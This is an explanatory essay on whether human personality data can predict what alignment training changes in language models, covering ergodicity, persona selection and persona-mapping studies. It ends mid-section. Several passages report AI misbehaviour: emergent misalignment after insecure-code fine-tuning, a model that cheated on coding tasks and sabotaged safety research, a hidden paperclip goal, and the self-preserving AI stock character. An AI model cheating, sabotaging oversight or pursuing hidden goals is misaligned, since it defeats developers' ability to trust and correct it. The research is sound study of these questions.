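# Language models as populations of personas, and what human personality data can say about alignment training

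## What is the argument, and which objection is it meant to answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chat assistants from these models. In alignment training, developers try to make the assistant behave as they intend, for example by telling the truth or refusing to help with a crime. They can train only a limited set of behaviours, and this training may also change behaviours they didn't set out to train. It would help to know beforehand which other behaviours will change.

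Psychologists have long measured which traits go together in people. If people who score high on honesty also tend to score high on kindness, then training a model to be more honest may also make it kinder. One reason to expect this is that a model learns from the writing of many people and can write like any of them, so it may be more like a population than a single person. A well-known objection from personality psychology is that a pattern that holds across people can be absent, or even reversed, within each person.

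### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers begin with pre-training. They give the network the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread, and adjust the network to better predict what comes next. They repeat this over an enormous body of text by many authors. The result is a base model, which Anthropic's *The persona selection model* likens to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

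To predict text well, a language model needs some representation of the characters in it, as well as a grasp of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. In the base model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same is true when it continues a speech by Barack Obama or a forum argument between five people. A persona is a character that a language model can write as, with its own traits and aims. It can be real, fictional or non-human, and examples include science-fiction robots and ordinary chatbots.

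A base model can serve as a crude assistant if developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and someone called "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's lines. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The Assistant was helpful in all of them, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. In post-training, developers run many such dialogues and adjust the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The Assistant is the default persona that a model writes as when it answers users. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the system that produces its lines. They hold that post-training selects and refines a persona that the base model could already write as, a hypothesis known as persona selection.

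Researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a chosen set of examples) to write insecure code, and afterwards it also expressed a wish to harm humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues use the idea of personas to explain this, arguing that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". Anthropic reasons in the same way about a version of Claude that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also sabotaged safety research, suggesting that the sort of person who cheats may also be subversive or malicious.

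That answer is a prediction about how training will change a single model, based on a fact about how people differ. Programmers who slip vulnerabilities into code are, on the whole, worse people than programmers who don't. Psychologists have warned one another for decades about using differences between people to infer how one individual will change.

### Between people and within one person

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how two quantities vary together. A between-person correlation is calculated across different people, using each person's typical level of two traits. It is positive if people who have more of one trait tend to have more of the other. A within-person correlation is calculated across many occasions for one person. It is positive if, when that person shows more of one thing than usual, they also tend to show more of the other.

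The standard illustration, from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker, is typing. The table gives invented figures for errors per hundred words by three typists at three paces.

| Typist | Slow pace | Usual pace | Fast pace | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30 words a minute, 8 errors | 35 words, 9 errors | 40 words, 10 errors | +1 |
| Average | 50 words a minute, 5 errors | 55 words, 6 errors | 60 words, 7 errors | +1 |
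| Expert | 70 words a minute, 2 errors | 75 words, 3 errors | 80 words, 4 errors | +1 |
| Between-person correlation | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Faster typists make fewer errors in any column, but in any row, the same typist makes more errors when typing faster. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, attribute this reversal to a third variable, typing ability, because better typists are both faster and more accurate. Ability varies widely between typists but hardly changes for one typist in an afternoon, so it affects the pattern in the columns but not the rows.

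Predicting a row from a column gives the wrong answer, and here even the direction is wrong. In the usual-pace column, errors fall by three for every twenty extra words a minute. An office manager who relied on that figure and told the novice to speed up from 35 words a minute to 40 would expect errors to drop from 9 to a little over 8, but they rise to 10.

The same thing can happen in less tidy data. In *Individuals are not small groups, II*, Kurz (2019) simulated fifty typists on fifty occasions each and found a correlation of about −0.70 across typists on a single occasion, while the correlations within individual typists clustered around +0.3. Kurz built the data to produce this result, so the simulation shows that the two kinds of correlation can differ, but not how often they do. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, a 2026 paper, describes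 a similar pattern in real quick decisions, where faster people are often also more accurate, although any one of them loses accuracy by trying to go faster. The two correlations can also have the same sign. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, since taller people are usually heavier and a child who grows taller usually gains weight.

Mistaking a group result for a fact about individuals is called the "ecological fallacy". Kurz traces the warning against it to Edward Thorndike in 1939 and to the sociologist William Robinson, who in 1950 advised researchers to assume that a correlation at the group level almost certainly differs from the one at the individual level.

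### Ergodicity

Peter Molenaar, a methodologist at Pennsylvania State University, gave the warning a mathematical basis. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) starts from a box of data whose three dimensions are persons, variables and occasions. A researcher can take a slice with many persons on one occasion, or one person on many occasions. In most of psychology, researchers use the first kind of slice but want to draw conclusions about the second.

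Ergodicity, a term from physics, is the condition under which that is safe. Statistics taken across a population at one moment must equal the statistics taken over time in each of its members. Write xᵢ(t) and yᵢ(t) for the scores of person i on two traits at occasion t. For the covariance, the raw quantity from which a correlation comes, the condition is

Cov over t [ xᵢ(t), yᵢ(t) ] = Cov over i [ xᵢ(t), yᵢ(t) ], for every person i and every occasion t.

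The left side describes one person over time, and the right side describes many people at a single time. Averages and variances have to match in the same way, so every row of the typing table would have to agree with every column. Smoking shows how strict this requirement is. If smoking were ergodic, then in a country where 20 per cent of adults smoke, each adult would be a smoker for 20 per cent of the time.

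For processes whose scores follow a normal distribution, Molenaar lists two requirements. The process must be stationary, with a constant average level, no cycles, and dependence between occasions that is determined only by the time between them. It must also be homogeneous, meaning that exactly the same dynamic model applies to every person. Learning and development violate the first requirement because the learner changes. An effect that is the same for everyone is not enough to meet the second. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a diary study in which a drink reduces every participant's anxiety by the same amount. Heavier drinkers are still more anxious than lighter drinkers, because people differ in their usual levels of both drinking and anxiety. The correlation across people therefore has the opposite sign from the effect within each person.

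Molenaar concludes that if either requirement fails, there is "no lawful relation" between the structure of differences across a population and the structure of variation within its members, so the population's structure might not describe any of them.

The objection applies directly to personality research. The Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) are trait factors, statistical summaries of traits that correlate across people. Robert McCrae and Oliver John, two leading proponents, wrote in 1992 that changes within a person seem to mirror the differences between persons. Hamaker, Molenaar and a colleague checked this in 2005 by running a separate factor analysis on each participant's daily diaries. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) report in *Ecological fallacy* that most participants needed fewer than five factors, and that different people had different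 kinds of factors.

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) is the best-known attempt to measure how large the gap is in practice. It reanalysed six existing data sets, each with many repeated measurements per person. In one of them, 78 people, some with anxiety or depressive disorders and some healthy, rated their moods on their phones four times a day for thirty days. Fisher and colleagues used the same ratings to compute a correlation over time for each person and a correlation across all 78 people for each of 78 sampled occasions.

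Across people, depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 on average. Within individuals, the correlation averaged 0.40 but ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, so worry and low mood rose and fell closely together in some participants and were nearly unrelated in others. Fear and avoidance correlated at 0.46 across people and 0.23 within them.

Across all six data sets, Fisher and colleagues made nine such comparisons. The averages agreed in four, all of them correlations between positive and negative mood, and disagreed in five. In every comparison the individual correlations spread at least twice as widely as the group ones, and nearly three times as widely on average. That ratio slightly exaggerates how much more individuals vary, because the same people appear in every cross-section, which makes the cross-sections similar. But the differences among individuals are real. With about 130 ratings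 per person, chance alone would give correlations of this size a spread of roughly 0.07, and the observed spread for worry and depressed mood was 0.22.

None of the nine pairs reversed its sign on average, so the typing example is an extreme case. These data suggest that the relation within a person usually has the same sign as the relation across the population, but is sometimes much weaker and varies so much between people that the group figure is a poor guide to any one of them. The data mostly concern passing moods, though, and honesty or kindness might behave differently.

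Researchers also disagree about how much follows when ergodicity fails. Replying to the study in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried argue that a group result may still apply to individuals once the analysis accounts for the relevant differences between people and changes over time. Borsboom and Haslbeck add that researchers established that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing different people. So when ergodicity fails, applying a population result to an individual requires a further reason specific to the case.

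### Why this threatens the use of human data

Suppose a large survey finds that more honest people also tend to be kinder, with a correlation of 0.4. A developer plans to train a model to be more honest and wants to know how this will affect its kindness. The developer might predict that raising honesty by one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) will raise kindness by 0.4 standard deviations.

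But the survey compares different people, while the developer is changing one model. Within a single person, more honesty could well go with less kindness. Someone who decides to be more candid than usual and tells a friend that her novel is dull is probably being less kind than usual. This is compatible with the survey, just as the novice's extra errors are compatible with the expert's clean pages. Something like upbringing or general decency may make some people both more honest and kinder than others, and being deliberately candid for a day doesn't change a person's upbringing or make them more decent.

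The developer cannot rely on the ergodic conditions here. Training changes the model, so the model's behaviour cannot be stationary during training, and the model is not a member of the surveyed population, subject to the same dynamics as the respondents. Better human data would not entirely solve this problem. Even a within-person correlation describes how two behaviours rise and fall together in ordinary life, whereas training is an intervention. Borsboom and Haslbeck treat the results of experimental manipulation and the correlations in one person's data as separate matters, and either can differ from the correlation across people.

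If the objection holds for language models, a century of personality data is the wrong kind of evidence for the developer's question, however good the surveys are.

### The population argument

The argument from populations accepts all of this about people. What it denies is that a language model stands where the single person stands.

The office manager can also get faster typing by giving the novice's work to the expert. Speed rises from 35 to 75 words a minute and errors fall from 9 to 3, as one would predict from the usual-pace column. The between-person correlation is the right one to consult for this kind of change, because the manager has changed who does the work without changing any typist. If a language model is like the office, and training it is like reassigning the work, then the psychologists' objection is sound but does not apply.

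Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A language model represents a distribution of personas, some more likely to appear than others. To test this premise one has to ask in what sense one language model is a population, since being able to imitate many characters might amount to less than that.
2. Traits covary across these personas as they do across people. The obvious test is whether a model's personas show the trait correlations found among people. If they do, it remains to ask whether the model reproduces people or descriptions of people, because text about honest characters may link honesty to kindness more neatly than life does.
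3. Training on one behaviour moves the model among its personas, towards those that would behave that way. The test here is whether fine-tuning acts like choosing a different persona.
4. So between-person correlations predict what else will change when developers train one behaviour. This is the conclusion, and it is open to testing from two sides: in theory, by working out when correlations between people would predict the effects of training, and in experiments, by checking whether human trait correlations predict which behaviours change together.

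Each premise is needed for a different reason. If only the second is false, developers could still measure correlations across the model's own personas and forecast from those, but surveys of people would be no use to them. If the third is false, the objection applies in full no matter how human the personas are, because the model would contain a population but training would do something other than select from it.

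The distinction between the two kinds of correlation also applies inside the model. A between-persona correlation describes how traits go together across the characters a model can write as, while a within-persona correlation describes how one character's behaviours go together across contexts. Users of a finished product mostly meet one character, the Assistant, in many contexts. Some training may leave that character in place and change only how it acts in certain situations, which would put the Assistant in the position of the novice whom the manager told to hurry. The argument therefore also needs to include an account of what can be learned about one deployed assistant from a population of personas.

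## In what sense is one language model a population?

A language model has no list of members, so anyone who compares it to a population has to say what the members are and how common each kind is. The usual approach is to treat the model as a mixture of many personas, with each piece of text coming from one of them.

### A mixture of authors

In symbols,

p(text) = Σ p(persona) × p(text | persona),

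where the sum runs over all the personas. The first factor, p(persona), is the weight of a persona, meaning the probability that it is the one writing. The weights add up to 1. The second factor is the probability that this persona would write this text.

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

p(persona | prompt) ∝ p(persona) × p(prompt | persona).

A prompt shifts weight toward the personas that fit it. If a document opens with a line of blank verse, weight shifts from software engineers to Elizabethan playwrights. The model's parameters don't change, and the new persona weights apply only to that document.

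In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) tried this out on an invented encyclopaedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels.

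The arithmetic is simple if the two sets don't overlap and are the same size. Before the first statement, each type of author has a weight of one third. A statement from set A rules out the B-type. An A-type author always writes statements from set A and an O-type author does so half the time, so their weights become two thirds and one third. After five statements from set A, the A-type's weight is 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

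The network learned to do something very similar. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time from the network's internal activity at the fifth token of an article. Under the assumptions above, even a perfect guesser would do no better after reading five statements. When Andreas set the network's internal state to its average for A-type articles, the network wrote as an A-type author 89 per cent of the time.

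These last two results matter more than the formula. Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture in endless ways, for example with a separate "persona" for every document, so the formula is true of every language model and can't show how any of them works. The mixture describes something about this network because the network represented who was writing, and changing that representation changed the text it produced.

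Models trained on real text provide similar evidence. Andreas describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, whose authors disagree about almost everything. One of its units learned to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and setting that unit to a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. In another study, Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked language models questions that people on the internet often get wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave away any answers, so these changes are what we would expect if the prompts shifted weight between truthful and credulous authors.

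Andreas extends the picture to the whole training corpus, which he treats as the work of a population of agents with beliefs and desires. Each agent forms an intention to communicate something and writes accordingly, and the language model learns a smoothed version of the resulting distribution of text. His claim is about the people who wrote the text and what a model must infer about them to predict it well. He doesn't claim that the model as a whole believes anything, since a corpus written by people who disagree contains no single set of beliefs for it to learn. He also doesn't claim that current models infer a complete mind. The experiments cover narrow matters such as a reviewer's mood, and all are in English.

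### Simulators and role play

Also in 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does without sharing that person's aims. On this view, it is a mistake to think of the model as an actor who wants to play parts. The view also allows for characters who appear nowhere in the training data, because a model that has learned how people and situations go together can combine them in new ways.

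*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adopts this vocabulary and describes a chatbot as role-playing. In its account, the chatbot starts with a distribution of characters that would fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation goes on, unlike an actor who has studied a part in advance.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it properly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot asked to think of an object, with nowhere to write it down, doesn't settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

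Characters differ from people in a human population because, like the object in the game, they are not fully determined in advance. A survey respondent has a level of honesty before the interview starts, but a character who has said only "Good morning" might have almost any level. The model fills it in when the text requires it, so measuring a character's honesty partly determines it.

Shanahan and colleagues leave open whether the model explicitly represents its characters internally. They also restrict their account to base models. They say fine-tuning may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and the characters.

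### Persona selection

Marks and colleagues apply the mixture to post-training. According to their persona selection model, the base model's distribution over personas includes rival hypotheses about the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each pair of request and reply in post-training acts as evidence, shifting probability toward the hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that reply. Prompts shift the distribution by the same rule, but post-training stores the change in the parameters, so it carries over to every later conversation.

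Post-training still produces a distribution over personas, and a user's messages can shift it further, so this account doesn't imply that the Assistant is one consistent character everywhere. It also allows post-training to teach new skills, such as the exact format for calling a search tool. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only reweights personas, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They leave open whether anything in the system pursues goals apart from its personas.

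The emphasis has therefore shifted since 2022. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the early picture as a model with a vast repertoire of short-lived characters, and the newer one as a model that, by default, predicts what one lasting character would do. The population argument relies on the early picture for a repertoire of characters that can form a population, and on the newer one for characters stable enough to have traits.

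### What counts as a member

Personality researchers face a practical version of this problem. A psychologist tests a questionnaire on a group and then uses it to assess individuals, so anyone who gives it to a language model must decide whether the model is a group or an individual. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) suggest that GPT-4 might be one individual whose answers vary a little when someone repeats a prompt, or that its next-word probabilities for a given prompt might be a population from which each answer draws one individual. They found earlier studies that took each view, and adopted each in turn in their own work.

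The choice is wider than that, because at least four things could count as a member.

In Andreas's account, the population consists of the people who wrote the training text, so its natural member is an author, while for janus and for Shanahan and colleagues it is a character. The difference matters in fiction, where one author can create many characters. Agatha Christie, for example, created Hercule Poirot, Miss Marple and many others. To continue one of her novels well, a model needs some representation of both the characters and the author who decides what happens to them.

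A prompted role is a character that a researcher requests by putting an instruction such as "answer as if you are an introvert" before each question. Most personality studies of language models create their populations this way because it produces variation to analyse. But the researcher then decides who is in the population, so prompting for fifty introverts and fifty extraverts doesn't show how common introverts are in the model.

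A repeated sample is simply another answer to the same prompt. It costs almost nothing, but it may supply hardly any variety. Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Without a persona in the prompt, the answers varied so little that a factor analysis was impossible, even at settings that make the choice of words more random. To get enough variation, the researchers either supplied personas or fixed the answer to the first question and let the model answer the other 59. (With that variation in hand, their factor analyses did not recover the five human factors.)

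Repeated samples from a chat assistant therefore resemble one person measured on several occasions more than a group of different people. Correlations across them would be closer to within-persona correlations than to between-persona ones. A between-persona correlation requires personas that differ from one another and that each persist long enough for someone to measure two traits. Prompted roles meet both requirements best, provided the role description is included with every question. If a researcher instead asks a base model about honesty in one conversation and kindness in another, with no description in either, the same character may not answer both times, so the two answers can't be paired as measurements of one persona.

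Philosophers debate which part of a language model, if any, could be a mind. Among the candidates that Beckmann and Butlin review are the model itself, the hardware that runs it and the model as it runs in a single conversation. They report David Chalmers's argument that the model itself is a poor candidate, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single characterisation fits. They add two candidates based on personas, one tied to a single conversation and one to the model as a whole. We can compute correlations without settling this debate, but we do need to distinguish the members of a population from the occasions on which we measure them. The two persona-based candidates match this distinction, because a persona that recurs across conversations can serve as a member and each conversation in which it appears can serve as an occasion.

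### Why the mixture is not a census

A training corpus represents people roughly in proportion to how much they write, whereas a census counts each person once. The corpus leaves out anyone who has never published anything.

This can change correlations as well as head counts. In an invented town of 100 people, 40 are both honest and kind, 40 are neither, 10 are honest but unkind, and 10 are kind but dishonest. The correlation between honesty and kindness is 0.6. If the ten honest but unkind people each post online ten times as often as anyone else, the correlation counted by posts falls to about 0.09, even though nobody in the town has changed. A model that learned from the posts could reproduce them perfectly and still give a poor estimate of the correlation that a survey would find.

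The population also includes fictional characters. Villains are far more common in novels and films than in real life, and writers often make them greedy, deceitful and cruel all at once. Characters by the same writer aren't independent, because they all reflect that writer's idea of which traits belong together. We may therefore learn less about how traits combine from a thousand characters by fifty novelists than from a thousand separate respondents.

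Some of the voices aren't human. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the artificial intelligence that turns on people to save itself is a stock character, familiar from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and that a chatbot can easily end up playing it. Marks and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 4. They began its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal and left the model to finish the sentence. It gave the goal as making paperclips. A machine obsessed with paperclips has long been the standard example of a misaligned system in writing on AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged that goal. More likely, the model completed the sentence as an AI speaker's, drawing on the goals that AI characters have in its training texts.

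The weight of these figures depends on how much text there is about them. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training data, which made the assistant behave worse. Descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect. Human populations differ in this respect, since writing more stories about dishonest accountants doesn't increase their number.

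Some text has no persona in any useful sense. Andreas notes that real corpora include text generated by automated processes or written without a particular message in mind. A bus timetable affects the model's predictions, but it can't be rated on a trait such as agreeableness.

These points are consistent with the claim that a model contains a population, but that population is specific to the model, and its make-up depends on the corpus, the post-training and the prompt. Before applying a correlation from a survey of people to a model, researchers would have to show that it still holds when the population has different members and weights them differently.

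### A map of the personas

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), is the most direct attempt to see how a model's personas relate to one another. They studied three post-trained models whose internals can be inspected: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta.

The researchers first worked with another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to list 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Claude also wrote five instructions for each role and a set of 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each combination of instruction and question produced one response, for a total of 1,200 per role. The model being studied also gave 1,200 responses in its default state, with either no instruction or one such as "Respond as yourself".

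A separate model then judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. It counted a response as partial if the responding model showed some features of the role but still called itself an AI. For each role with enough usable responses, Lu and colleagues averaged the responding model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The average is a vector, a long list of numbers that gives the role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A role could have one vector for full performances and another for partial ones, so there are more than 275 vectors.

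They then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction, or component, along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. If roles differed in hundreds of unrelated ways, describing them would take hundreds of components. The table gives the number of components that account for 70 per cent of the variance, both for the roles and for a second run that used 240 traits, such as "acerbic", instead.

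| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance among roles | Components for 70% of the variance among traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

So the personas in these models differ along fairly few dimensions, which is encouraging for predicting one feature of a persona from another. But in ordinary chat responses, the map's components accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in the activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

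The first component was much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. Lu and colleagues interpret this component as a measure of how much a persona resembles the Assistant. The later components differed more between models. The second one in Qwen and Llama ran from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers and procrastinators, while in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

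The default Assistant sits almost at one end of the first component. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the two most extreme roles at the ends, it was 0.03 from the nearer end. On each of the next nine components it was well inside the range, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. In all three models, the generalist was among the roles most similar to it.

The Assistant, the character developers most want to predict, is an outlier on the dimension that most separates the model's personas. This complicates the population argument, because a correlation summarises a whole population and can describe its extremes badly even when it describes the middle well.

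The map's reliability depends partly on the list of roles. Claude wrote the list, so the roles are not a sample from the distribution of any of the three models, and the analysis gave every role equal weight, whether leviathan or lawyer. A list with fewer monsters and more ordinary jobs might have produced a different first component. The partial performances may also have contributed to the result, since they differ from the full ones in that the model still calls itself an AI. However, the run with traits had no such pairs of partial and full performances, and its first component was similar, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. Lu and colleagues call their set of roles "likely incomplete". Letting a base model write many documents from an empty prompt, and recording the personas that appear, would come closer to random sampling.

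It is also uncertain how much of the map existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and found that their first three components closely matched, with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 means an identical direction. However, the post-trained model wrote all the responses used in this comparison, and the researchers recorded the base model's activations as it processed them. The result shows that the two versions represent the same responses in nearly the same way, but not that the base model would produce these characters by itself, or how often.

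A second experiment comes closer to that, because the base models did the writing. Lu and colleagues took what they call the Assistant Axis, the direction in the post-trained models that runs from the average role to the default Assistant. They added it to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and people who called themselves friendly and kind, and mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose less often. So the direction already represented a type of helpful human before post-training, and its association with being an AI seems to have come later.

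Two later studies suggest that this map of personas is too simple. *PersonaManifold* (2026) placed about 2,000 personas in three models and found that the space they occupy is curved, so a straight line between two personas can misstate how far apart they are. The error was largest where the curved path was furthest from the straight line. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that even the Assistant is not quite the same character in every language. The similarity between the direction that represents the Assistant in English and its counterpart in other languages was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for languages with little.

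## Do a model's personas show the trait correlations found among people?

The second premise of the population argument is that traits correlate across a model's personas as they do across people. Researchers test this by having a model answer personality questionnaires while playing many characters, then comparing the correlations in its answers with those in people's answers. Most early studies found poor agreement. Some recent ones have found that models get the pattern of correlations largely right but make them too strong.

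In some of these studies, the model invents the characters. In others, researchers supply short descriptions and ask the model to answer as the person described. In still others, researchers give the model a real person's answers to one questionnaire and ask how that person would answer others.

The source of the personas matters because a correlation across personas depends on both how common each persona is and how each persona answers. Researchers who start from the answers of 800 real people take the mix of personas from human data, so they test only how the model fills in the remaining answers. An experiment directly tests the model's own population only when the model invents the characters, because the model then supplies both the mix and the answers.

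### Characters that the model invents

In an early study, *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) asked GPT-4 for 2,000 personas in batches of twenty. Each had an age, a gender, an occupation and a description of a few phrases, such as a quiet software engineer who loves puzzles. A later version of GPT-4 then completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire ten times for each persona, with the items in random order, and the researchers averaged the results. They repeated the procedure with questionnaires on sensation seeking, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

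A principal component analysis of the ten Big Five items gave five clear components, one for each trait, although the request for personas hadn't mentioned the Big Five. This is unsurprising because the questionnaire has only two items per trait, and the two are near opposites, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". A model that answers according to the items' meaning will give opposite answers to each pair, and five such pairs are enough to produce five components.

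The correlations between different traits are more informative. The table compares some of them with the figures that de Winter and colleagues took from earlier research on people.

| Pair of traits | GPT-4's personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Neuroticism and extraversion | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | −0.24 | −0.32 |
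| Neuroticism and openness | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −0.72 | −0.43 |
| Extraversion and narcissism | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Extraversion and psychopathy | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Among GPT-4's personas, two of the five correlations between Big Five traits have the opposite sign from those found in people. In human surveys, outgoing people are slightly more conscientious than reserved people, but GPT-4's outgoing personas are less conscientious than its reserved ones. Extraversion and psychopathy are unrelated in people but strongly related in the personas. When the correlations agree in direction, GPT-4's are usually stronger, as in nine of the ten that the researchers list as consistent with earlier findings.

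Some of the disagreement may come from a lack of variety among the personas. They averaged 4.89 out of 5 on thoroughness, so GPT-4 had invented hardly any careless ones. When nearly all the personas have the same score, a few unusual ones can determine the correlation.

The correlations also depended on how the researchers asked for the personas. They generated four more sets of 2,000 personas. Asking for "realistic" people changed the correlations little, but asking for "cinematic" ones, which produced Indiana Jones and Ellen Ripley, changed them more. It also roughly tripled the spread of Machiavellianism scores and quadrupled that of psychopathy scores. So the correlation between two traits can vary with the prompt, even when GPT-4 invents all the characters. Like Claude's list of roles in *The Assistant Axis*, personas written on request are not a random sample of a model's characters.

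### Short descriptions

Sühr and colleagues had language models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as characters from 100 short descriptions, made up of statements such as "I love to hike". Their factor analyses of the answers failed to recover the Big Five. In people, the items form five groups, and within each group the items worded in opposite directions, such as those for being talkative and being quiet, separate clearly. In GPT-4's answers, these opposite items separated only to a limited extent, and in those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 even less.

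One reason was that the models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. Sühr and colleagues gave the three models a different Big Five questionnaire, without personas, and measured how much each one agreed with both statements and their opposites. A consistent respondent scores 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89 per cent of a sample of more than a million people.

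This is a failure of measurement invariance, which requires a test to relate to the trait it measures in the same way in two populations. If personas' scores on traits such as extraversion partly reflect a readiness to tick "agree", the correlations between those scores partly reflect it too. The researchers also found that a standard check could miss the problem. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the items of a scale go together, and 0.7 is usually acceptable. Llama 2's answers reached 0.94, but the five-factor model fitted them very badly.

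*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) compared two kinds of persona description. One set contained 150 sketches of four or five sentences each, taken from an existing collection, and the other contained 1,000 profiles built from the age, occupation, income and other background details of participants in a large BBC survey. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 104 questionnaire items for every description, and the researchers compared the Big Five answers with those of 123,828 survey participants.

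GPT-4 did best with the sketches. Most items related to their traits about as strongly as they do in people, but the neuroticism items did not. The correlations between traits were also much higher than in people. With the background profiles, the five factors could not be recovered from GPT-4's answers. For both models, only three or four of the 13 scales reached an alpha of 0.7.

Petrov and colleagues point out that background details are only weakly related to personality. A description of a 45-year-old nurse with two children doesn't determine how anxious she is, so the model may answer one item as if she were calm and the next as if she were nervous. They also sent each item to the model in a separate request, so its earlier answers could not guide later ones. These results may therefore show that the descriptions did not create stable characters, rather than that stable characters lack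 the trait correlations found among people.

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from three GPT models with those of 365 people in Britain. Each model provided 401 sets of answers without being assigned a character. Only the temperature varied, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. One questionnaire measured six traits, including honesty and humility, and the other measured four dark traits, including sadism.

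GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made a factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the factors were mostly arbitrary, and the first factor consisted almost entirely of items with reversed wording. In people, honesty and humility correlated with the four dark traits at between −0.33 and −0.57. The correlations were weaker in GPT-4, around −0.23, and in GPT-3.5 they were about +0.41 for all four traits. Correlations this uniform seem to reflect a tendency to choose high or low numbers more than a relationship between honesty and the dark traits.

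Peereboom and colleagues treat these repeated samples as members of a population, but the samples are more like one person tested on several occasions. The absence of human personality factors among them is therefore weak evidence about how traits correlate across different personas. The study gives a stronger reason not to take an assistant's scores on a human questionnaire at face value.

### Starting from real people's answers

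The more encouraging results come from experiments in which the model is given much more information about each person. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used data from 816 people in China who had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine others, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, coping and resilience. For each person, the researchers gave models from seven developers the 20 Big Five answers and asked them to complete the other nine questionnaires as that person.

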